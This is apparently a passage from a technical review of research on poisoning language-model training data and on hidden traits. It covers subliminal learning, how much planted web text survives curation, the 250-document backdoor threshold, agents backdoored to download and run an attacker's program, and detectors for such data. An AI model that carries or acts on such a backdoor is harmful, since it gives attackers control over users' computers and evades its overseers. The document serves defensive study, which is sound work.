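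Further training on good examples can hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), training a GPT-4o model on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers reduced its misalignment to near zero on the eight standard questions. The model still gave misaligned answers to two of them when its instructions resembled the original coding data.

The published rates are also hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rates depend on the dataset, the model, the judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general ability, and a judge may wrongly score the resulting bad answers as misaligned.

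### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it, unlike insecure code, which contains a flaw that an auditor could find. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, to express a love of owls while it continued lists of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted lists and fine-tuned another copy, the student, on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction caused no such shift.

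Misalignment can spread in the same way. The team used a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code as the teacher and removed lists containing ominous numbers such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of aligned teachers. In another test, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The team discarded 56 percent of them for being wrong or looking misaligned, but a student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time.

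Neither people nor a language model could reliably find references to the traits in the filtered data. When the researchers put the number lists in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, its preferences did not change.

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason why such transfer can happen. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same weights and that training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ. On any input, the teacher's output will now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

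Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are about. The result covers one small step from a shared starting point, so it doesn't show how large the effect will be after full training.

In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, traits generally did not pass between different base models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found further limits in open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Transfer was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions in the prompt. One student named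 the wolf in 50 percent of answers when the instructions matched its training, but in only 13 percent when the team removed them.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found some transfer when training all the weights, and between models with different starting weights, corpora and architectures, though it was much weaker between unlike models. Among students that showed the trait more strongly than every control model, the median increase in the preference was 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model. It was less than 1 point when the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their pre-training data. Most of these models had only 160 million weights. Despite the paper's title, the students learned the trait in training after pre-training.

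The type of data seems to matter less. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing the data often fails to prevent it, and that changing the training method worked better. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that some fine-tuning data kept its effect despite all 11 data-level defences they tested.

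A web corpus mixes text from many people and models, so a model trained on it is less likely to pick up a trait from any one of those models. The risk is probably greater when a developer trains on synthetic data from an earlier version of the same model. In a related pre-training experiment, *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues altered less than 0.005 percent of the tokens and made models learn secret responses that never appeared in the training text.

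### Predicting behaviour from a model's representations

If reading the data doesn't reveal a trait, a model's internal response to the data might. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call the task of predicting unintended behaviour before training Data2Behavior. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the untrained model (the model as it is before fine-tuning) on each example in the dataset. At every layer, record the representation of the last token, then average these over all the examples to get h.
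2. Ask the model test questions. While it answers, replace each layer's representation a with a + αh, where α sets the strength of the change.
3. Measure how often the behaviour appears in the answers and compare this with the model's normal rate.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers and three examples produced (1, 4), (3, 2) and (2, 3). Their average is (2, 3). With α = 2, a representation of (5, 1) would become (9, 7). The model's weights don't change.

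The team tested the method on data that appeared unrelated to four hidden preferences, and on ordinary instructions and code. For the last four rows of the table, they measured how often attack prompts got an unsafe answer. All the figures are for Qwen3-14B.

| Behaviour and dataset | Before | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Names New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
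| Names Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Names the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Unsafe answers, instructions with safety topics | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Unsafe answers, instructions without safety topics | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Unsafe answers, secure code | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Unsafe answers, insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The predictions for the panda, the UK and both code datasets were within 5 points of the result. The prediction for Reagan was far too low, and the prediction for New York was in the wrong direction. The researchers found nothing in the four preference datasets using keyword searches or GPT-4o, which they had told about subliminal learning.

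All eight predictions were increases, and seven of the eight rates rose, so always predicting an increase would have got as many directions right. The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and chose one that brought out the behaviour strongly while the text stayed coherent, a choice that favours predicting an increase. However, the method also predicted no notable shift for four comparison datasets without the hidden preferences, and was right for three.

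Some of the predicted shift may have little to do with the data, because disturbing the model in either direction may weaken its refusals. For the instructions with safety topics, adding twice the average raised the unsafe rate to 47.3 percent, but subtracting the same amount raised it to 48 percent.

The method is faster than fine-tuning. For the panda dataset, it took 449 seconds on one chip, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, and 708 seconds with Gemma 3, compared with 7,371. Four examples were enough to predict some increase for Reagan, but every example in that dataset came from the same biased source. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, 250 planted ones would contribute one part in 40 million to the average. Finding them would require comparing individual examples, as representation-based backdoor detectors do.

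Wang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. Before pre-training, there is no trained model to run, so an auditor would have to use an earlier model and hope the new one would respond similarly. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

### Forecasts from reading the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a method that needs only the data and the model's answers to questions. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a model on a dataset would significantly increase one kind of failure, such as deception or flattery. The questions cover 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

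Leading language models were poor at predicting whether fine-tuning on a dataset would increase a particular failure when they were shown 100 examples and asked for a probability. Given a random case in which the failure increased and another in which it didn't, they assigned the higher probability to the first only 48 to 65 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. The team's own system reached 80 percent. It uses an AI agent to read the dataset and rate how strongly it encourages both the failure in question and misbehaviour in general. A statistical model then combines these ratings with how often the failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the model already shows it. The prediction depended mostly on the rating for misbehaviour in general.

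A system with a score of 80 percent can still raise many false alarms. This one classified 69.7 percent of cases correctly on a test set in which half the failures increased, but only about 22 percent increased in the original test set. If the system is equally accurate whether or not a failure increases, about three in five of its warnings on the original set would be false. The benchmark used multiple-choice questions to measure failures after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and Chen and colleagues leave pre-training to future work.

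### Which step of the proxy argument fails

In the 4chan experiment, the base models learned to write toxic text, as expected from the proxy argument. The argument did not hold after post-training, which reduced toxicity more in the models trained on some 4chan text than in the model trained on none.

When emergent misalignment occurs, the content of the training data does not reveal everything the model learns. A model trained on insecure code learns to write it, as an auditor would expect, but it also learns behaviour that resembles nothing in the data.

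With subliminal learning and *Winter Soldier*, an auditor may correctly report that a dataset never mentions a trait or a secret response, but the model may acquire it anyway. Data2Behavior tries to avoid this problem by measuring a model's response to the data, but its predictions are still too unreliable to show that a dataset is safe.

Provenance may be more useful than content in such cases. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine where training data came from and which models generated it. An auditor who can't see a preference for owls in a list of numbers may still be able to find out which model wrote the list and ask that model about its favourite animal.

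## Estimating how much planted data can enter a corpus and what it does

To change a model through its pre-training data, an attacker has to put text where a crawler will find it, and enough of that text has to survive curation. The amount needed depends on the behaviour the attacker wants and on the training that follows. Researchers have measured all of these, but no experiment described here traces planted text from a live website to a model that people use.

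### Early estimates

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) showed that an outsider could cheaply change large public datasets. LAION distributes links instead of images, so anyone who buys an expired domain that appears in those links controls what later users download from that domain. For about $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

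The same team argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens. This would affect about 0.27 percent of Dolma, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The share would be much smaller in Dolma 3, where Wikipedia supplies 0.067 percent of the documents. Altering 6.5 percent of those would change about 0.004 percent of the corpus. In the imaginary corpus of 10 billion documents, that is still about 435,000, far more than some backdoors need.

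### The HalfLife estimate for public comments

Wikipedia is a single, closely watched site. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that runs through the whole web, the comment sections under articles and blog posts. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the probability that text posted in a comment on a crawled page ends up in a corpus:

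P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page survives curation)

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the step before. The team estimated all three without posting anything on real websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4 percent. They then replaced the comments in saved copies with test text and ran the copies through the text extraction software used for Dolma 3, which kept 71.9 percent of the test comments. When they applied Dolma 3's filters, 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 percent of crawled pages.

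| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The rule-based filters remove the most during curation, discarding 71 percent of the pages that reach them. Deduplication made no difference. The filters evaluate whole pages, and the test comments had no significant effect on whether a page passed. Planted comments mostly disappear because curation discards most web pages anyway.

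By this estimate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those would have no comment section, and an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 pages. But many comment sections require an account. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found forms open to anyone on only 23 percent of pages with comments. Counting only open forms would lower the overall estimate from 0.13 to about 0.03 percent. Spam protection that is invisible in a saved page would lower it further.

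The team compares the 0.13 percent with Wikipedia's 0.067 percent share of Dolma 3 to show that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. However, the 0.13 percent is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus. The 0.13 percent also assumes that the attacker posts on every page that has comments, so it is an upper limit for this route.

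Other ways of planting text can turn out not to work. Advertisers also place text on other people's websites, so the team examined more than a million advertising slots in saved pages. None contained a text advertisement, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. The team then loaded 10,000 pages with scripts running and still found no text written by advertisers.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which can remove planted text that the filters miss. In one test, rewriting removed strings of random characters from about 99 percent of documents. It was less effective against fluent text, and a planted claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65 percent of documents.

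### Tools that already target crawlers

Some website owners already serve misleading text to AI crawlers. The Poison Fountain service generates text and code with deliberate errors for this purpose. Crawler traps such as Nepenthes generate endless linked pages of nonsense, mainly to waste a crawler's time. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for the output of eight such sites that Reddit users had disclosed.

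In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 different documents containing output from three of the sites. Nepenthes accounted for 495, a trap on someone's blog for 55, and Poison Fountain for 14. The archives used for Olmo 3 averaged about 2.4 billion pages each. If the 2026 archives were similar in size, the 564 documents made up about one page in 26 million.

The true number is higher. The count leaves out two sites run by the developer of another trap, Iocaine, because no Reddit post had disclosed them. Common Crawl held 4,353 different documents from those two sites. Poison Fountain's output is also hard to trace when other websites pass it on, because the service generates new text for every request, leaving no fixed wording to search for.

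Very little of this material is known to have reached a finished corpus. Zhang and colleagues checked the more than 443 million documents in the parts of FineWeb built from two 2025 crawls and found one Nepenthes page. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those crawls, so about 3 percent survived. That matches the 3.0 percent that survived when they ran archived Nepenthes pages through their own copy of FineWeb's pipeline.

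Code from Poison Fountain is harder to filter out. The team collected 2,000 responses from the service and ran the code through the public pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of programming models. The pipeline checks the form of code but not whether it works, and it kept 93.6 percent of the service's code, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5 percent of a sample of the service's code, and in 65.2 percent of the part of that sample that passed the pipeline.

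The 93.6 percent figure applies only if someone first uploads the code to a repository, because StarCoder2's corpus comes from code repositories and Poison Fountain sends its output to web crawlers. C4's pipeline kept 50.8 percent of the service's text, FineWeb's kept 13.0 percent and DCLM's kept 0.1 percent.

Zhang and colleagues trained no models on this material, so its effect is unknown. Text with scattered errors and no trigger is more likely to make a model slightly less accurate than to give it a backdoor, and 14 documents would probably have no measurable effect.

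### How many documents a simple backdoor needs

Early research on planted pre-training data measured it as a percentage of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted several backdoors in models with up to 7 billion weights by controlling 0.1 percent of the pre-training data. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, 0.1 percent is 10 million documents. If the required share stayed the same, larger corpora would be harder to attack.

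Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of planted documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and corpus size, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, using three random seeds each time, for 72 models in all.

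The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by having each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text was then noticeably garbled. With 250 or 500 planted documents, the average rise was above 200 at every model size. With 100, the backdoor did not work, so the threshold for this behaviour lies between 100 and 250 documents.

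The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both. This gives defenders reason to doubt that a growing corpus will dilute planted documents until they are harmless.

The team found the same pattern when they trained a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model was trained on.

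The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the hidden behaviour was to comply with harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers fitted this equation:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and k is the number planted. With 30 planted examples among 1,000, the equation gives a success rate of 80 percent. With 30 among 100,000, it gives 76 percent, so making the dataset a hundred times larger lowers the success rate by only four percentage points. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same results, so this one is unreliable outside the range they tested.

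Clean text probably dilutes a backdoor so little partly because it doesn't contain the trigger, so it doesn't contradict what the planted documents teach about the trigger. Clean examples can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists, with other names or no name in the prompts, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael.

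In the first dataset, the name and the number task always appeared together, so the model could not learn which of them went with German. In the ordinary lists, the task appeared without the name. When Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 30,000 lists, the success rate was highest, at 59 percent, when 30 percent of the lists were planted, and zero when all of them were. These results come from fine-tuning, and the effect may not occur in pre-training. Still, they are a reason not to judge planted data by its share of the dataset, or by training a model on the suspicious part alone.

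The number 250 also may not hold in other settings. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can have, and the largest corpus in the experiment had 260 billion tokens, while the Olmo 3 mix has about 23 times as many. The number of examples needed can also depend on training settings. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the number needed for 80 percent success rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value.

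### Backdoors in agents

A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's program is more dangerous than one that makes an assistant print gibberish, because it can give the attacker control of a computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether planted pre-training data could create such a backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with 0.1 percent planted. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands, using clean data for post-training that included fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The hidden behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from an address the attacker controls.

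The researchers tested two kinds of trigger: a type of file path that could appear in a user's own request, and a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. They sampled 32 responses from the agent for each of about 1,000 prompts per trigger. Their main measure of the attacker's success is the share of prompts for which the command appears in at least one of the 32 responses. The table gives this share and the rate for a single response, averaged over three training runs, for the more effective of two kinds of planted document.

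| Model size | File path, any of 32 | File path, single | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

On average, the agent runs the command about half the time. The 92.7 percent figure is higher because it counts a success if the agent runs the command in any of 32 attempts. That measure makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but the lower figure is better for estimating the risk of a single request.

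The rare string also worked much better in some prompts than in others. The command appeared at least once in 32 responses for only 10.5 percent of prompts, whereas it would have done so for about 44 percent if every response had the same 1.8 percent chance of containing it.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The 4-billion-parameter models trained with planted data averaged 58.5 percent on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. The agents never produced the hidden command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger. They produced it in at most 0.06 percent of responses to the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed.

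Testing the base model could also have missed the problem. For the rare string, the success rate in the largest model was 0.4 percent after pre-training and 13.1 percent after fine-tuning. The team attributes this to the base model not yet having learned the conversation format that the agent uses. An auditor who tests for backdoors only before post-training may therefore conclude too early that there are none.

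The backdoor became much weaker with less planted data. The team tested this with the rare-string trigger in the largest model, using one training run for each amount. The success rate, counting a success if any of 32 responses succeeded, was 20.0 percent with 0.1 percent planted data, 0.8 percent with 0.01 percent, and 1.4 percent with 0.0005 percent (equivalent to 2,500 documents). The small rise at the end is probably noise. These figures are not directly comparable with the 92.7 percent, which is for the file-path trigger.

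With only 250 planted documents, the agents never produced the command in any of five runs, which together covered all three sizes and both triggers. This does not contradict the gibberish result, because the behaviour is more complicated, the models went through much more training afterwards, and the documents were shorter. The reported shares imply about 200 tokens per document, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 2,500 of these documents contain only slightly more text than 250 of the gibberish documents.

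### What post-training removes

Hu and colleagues found that clean preference training and reinforcement learning had little effect on the file-path backdoor in the largest model. Its success rate was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent at the end of training. Other backdoors have been much easier to remove.

In the language-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero. But the examples taught the exact opposite of the hidden behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to counteract. Souly and colleagues did not post-train the 72 gibberish models. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* did post-train models with a similar backdoor, which survived both fine-tuning and preference training, while a backdoor that made models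 comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

That difference makes sense if post-training mainly removes the behaviors it addresses. Safety training contains many harmful requests and refusals, but little that would discourage gibberish after a strange string or a particular command after a file path. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training on harmlessness data deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, which is at least compatible with this explanation.

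Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor if the hidden behaviour earns a reward. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used fine-tuning data to teach agents to consult an outside tool controlled by an attacker. After fine-tuning, the agents did so in at most 0.2 percent of tests. The tool gave correct answers, so using it earned a higher reward than working alone. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which the attacker had not altered, the rate rose to 40 to 98 percent on prompts like those in training and 13 to 30 percent on new ones. The experiment began with planted fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show that a web page could start the same process.

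### The disagreement over scale

Current leading models are far larger than any in these experiments, so it matters whether planted data becomes more or less effective as models grow. The results appear to conflict. A fixed number of documents worked equally well at every model size in the gibberish experiment, but success rose steeply with size in the agent experiment, and Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning.

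Graf's team trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included planted text favouring one brand over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The planted text had no trigger, so this was not a backdoor. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. When 0.1 percent of the training text was planted, this rate rose by 19 to 21 percentage points in base models of every size. After fine-tuning, about 40 percent of the increase remained in the smallest model and under 15 percent in the two largest.

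The three teams held different things constant:

| Experiment | Planted amount as models grow | Clean data as models grow | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly, gibberish | Fixed | Grows | Falls |
| Hu, agents | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Graf, brands | Grows | Grows | Fixed |

The first two findings are therefore compatible. A larger model may learn more from each planted document, while the extra clean data weakens the effect, and these two influences could roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues suggest something similar, citing *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), which found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from planted data more quickly on average, although the Gemma 2 models probably followed the opposite trend. In the agent experiment, the amount of clean data did not grow, so it did not offset the effect of model size.

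Hu and colleagues also ran a few tests close in design to the gibberish experiment. They planted 50,000 documents with the rare string and let the corpus grow with the model. The success rate was 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and results varied widely between runs in the main experiment, so they are too little evidence to establish a trend. Still, the steady rise in success with model size has been observed only when the planted share stayed constant.

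The brand experiment also fits a constant count better than it first appears, at least before fine-tuning. Its models trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the planted amounts can be worked out. The model with 65 million weights and 0.1 percent planted saw about 2.6 million planted tokens. The model with 709 million weights and 0.01 percent planted saw about 2.8 million, among 11 times as much text. Their preferences rose by almost the same amount:

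| Planted tokens | Model size | Planted share | Rise in base model | Rise after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

The results conflict on what remains after post-training. The larger models kept less of the brand preference, but the larger agents were more likely to run the hidden command. The trigger may explain the difference. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including those about brands, and a larger model may learn the new style more thoroughly. That training doesn't cover a backdoor whose trigger never appears in it. The hidden command is also a long exact string, which larger models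 may be better at memorizing. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The largest model in the brand experiment was also only about a third the size of the largest agent, so the trend could change at sizes that Graf's team did not test.

### A mathematical model of the damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, offer another reason why experiments might disagree. They studied how planted data damages a model's general quality. Their measure is

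Δ = (perplexity with planted data / perplexity without it) − 1

where both models are tested on clean text. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the other has 21, Δ is 0.05. In their experiments with language models, the damage approximately followed Δ = C × εᵃ, where ε is the planted share and C and a are constants fitted to the results.

The measured values of the exponent a were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. The simplest theory predicts that a is 2. In that theory, a small planted share ε moves the model's weights a distance proportional to ε. Training has already brought the clean model to a minimum of its error, so for small movements the error grows with the square of the distance. Cutting the planted share by a factor of ten would then reduce the damage by a factor of 100.

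To explain this, the researchers solved a much simpler model, a form of linear regression in which a few extreme examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples protects against planted data but also discards useful information. The exponents are fractional because the best compromise depends on the planted share. They also depend on a number q that describes the data, with lower values meaning more extreme examples. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the numbers of weights and examples grow in proportion, and 2 − 2/q if examples are plentiful compared with weights.

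For q = 3, the two exponents are 0.6 and 1.33. Cutting the planted share tenfold would reduce the damage by a factor of 4 in the first case and about 21 in the second. Two teams studying the same kind of planted data could therefore find very different trends if they used different amounts of data per weight.

The experiments on scale differ in the number of training tokens per weight. The main gibberish runs used 20 at every size, and the brand experiment used 40. The agents all trained on the same corpus, so the smallest had 167 tokens per weight and the largest had 25. Part of the apparent effect of size in the agent experiment could come from this difference.

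The theory cannot confirm that explanation, because it predicts general damage, not how often a trigger works. Halder and colleagues also planted larger shares than backdoor studies usually do. Testing the explanation directly would require planting the same backdoor in models of several sizes, varying the clean data and the number of planted documents separately, and giving every model the same post-training. Each combination would also need several runs, since the file-path trigger's success rate in agents with 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24 to 84 percent across three runs that differed only in random seed.

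## Screening text for backdoor data before training

Developers can screen a corpus for planted documents before paying for a training run. Several kinds of detector need only the data and an existing model. Each relies on planted text differing from ordinary text in a particular way, and misses planted text that doesn't. Researchers have tested these detectors mostly on fine-tuning data, where planted examples usually made up at least 1 percent of the data. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, 250 planted ones would make up a share 400,000 times smaller than 1 percent.

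### Perplexity thresholds

The simplest detector flags text that surprises a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

where the sum covers every token in the text. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. A fourth, out-of-place token with a probability of 0.00001 raises it to 100. The auditor scores every document, chooses a cut-off and flags everything above it.

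The method relies on planted text reading oddly. Even when it does, averaging over a long document can hide it. In a document of 930 tokens, the average length in the imaginary corpus, the same out-of-place token would raise perplexity only from 10 to 10.1.

ONION, an older method, avoids the averaging problem by removing one word at a time and checking whether the perplexity falls. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, tested it on two sets of Chinese–English translations and a set of questions and answers. It found every planted example whose trigger was a rare word, but it also flagged 59 to 85 percent of the ordinary examples, because most sentences contain some word whose removal lowers the perplexity.

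In other tests, the planted text did not read oddly. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, planted examples in three fine-tuning datasets of 10,000 to 20,000 examples. They scored planted and ordinary inputs with GPT-2, an early language model, and set the cut-off to flag at most 5 percent of the ordinary ones.

| Dataset | Median perplexity, ordinary | Median perplexity, planted | Recall |
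|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive topics | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

Deleting 5 percent of the examples at random would have caught more. Wu and colleagues point out that flagging unusually low perplexity might work better. Judging by their figures, a random planted tweet had lower perplexity than a random ordinary one about 90 percent of the time. But an auditor wouldn't know in advance whether to look for high or low perplexity, and the low-perplexity text in a web corpus includes many licences, cookie notices and other boilerplate.

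In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with 100 planted and 100 ordinary reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that developers use to train reasoning models. A cut-off that caught 15 percent of the planted traces also flagged 18 percent of the ordinary ones.

The results are better for some simple triggers. *BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) filtered training data for a Hindi text classifier using perplexity scores from several language models. This reduced the average success rates of two attacks by 46.4 and 44.1 percent, which is useful, but many attempts still succeeded.

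A perplexity filter can fail without the auditor noticing, because a cut-off set at the top 5 percent flags 5 percent of any corpus, with or without planted data. To test the filter, the auditor can add harmless documents with a made-up trigger to a copy of the data and count how many it flags. This measures recall only for planted text that resembles the test documents.

### Unusual word frequencies

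Another approach is to flag examples containing words that are much more common in the suspect dataset than in a trusted reference dataset. For each word, the auditor divides its count in the suspect dataset by its count in the reference. Suppose the two datasets are the same size. If "marmalade" occurs 520 times in the suspect data and 4 times in the reference, its ratio is 130. An ordinary word such as "recipe" might occur 900 times in the suspect data and 850 times in the reference, a ratio of about 1.1.

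Draganov and colleagues used this method on instruction data in a study based on a dataset of 52,000 examples. To avoid dividing by zero, they treated any word missing from the reference as having occurred once. They set the cut-off so that the filter flagged 5 percent of a separate, ordinary dataset. The filter stopped standard poisoning attacks but failed against a subtler kind.

Labelled data can serve as its own reference, because a backdoor's trigger phrase is much more common under one label than the other. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, worked with reviews labelled positive or negative. In a typical experiment, 181 of the positive reviews (5 percent) contained a trigger phrase. They found that word counts could both detect the backdoor and identify the words in its trigger. Most of their experiments used a model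 with only 80 million weights.

Web pages have no such labels, and the signal is much weaker in a corpus. If "marmalade" occurs in one document in 100,000, then 100,000 of the 10 billion documents in the imaginary corpus contain it, and adding 250 planted documents would raise its ratio to only 1.0025. Counting phrases instead of single words would help, because "marmalade lighthouse" might never occur in the reference, which would give it a ratio of at least 250. But a huge number of harmless phrases would also have high ratios, including the names of products, politicians and games that became known after the reference data was collected. When the method fails on a corpus, the top of its list will probably consist of such names and spam.

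### Clusters of near-identical responses

Many backdoors make a model produce one particular output, so the planted examples that teach it may all contain nearly the same response. Chen and colleagues built a detector called RFTC on this assumption. It works on data that consists of prompts and responses:

1. A small existing model answers each prompt.
2. The software splits the response in the dataset into sentences and measures how many of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the small model's answer. If any sentence has very little overlap, the example becomes a suspect.
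3. It turns each suspect response into a list of numbers, one for each word. A word gets a high number if it is frequent in that response but rare in the others.
4. It groups the lists into as many as ten clusters. It treats the most spread-out cluster as ordinary and the others as planted.

Suppose a translation dataset contains 200 examples that end with the same insult. The small model leaves the insult out when it translates the prompts, so all 200 examples look suspicious, along with many ordinary examples that it translated badly. The 200 planted responses form a tight cluster because they share the insult, while the bad translations have little in common.

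In the main tests, 1 to 5 percent of the examples were planted. RFTC caught 96 to 99.8 percent of them and wrongly flagged almost no clean ones. The backdoors worked in 80 to 99 percent of triggered tests before filtering and in none afterwards, because the planted examples that RFTC missed were too few to have an effect.

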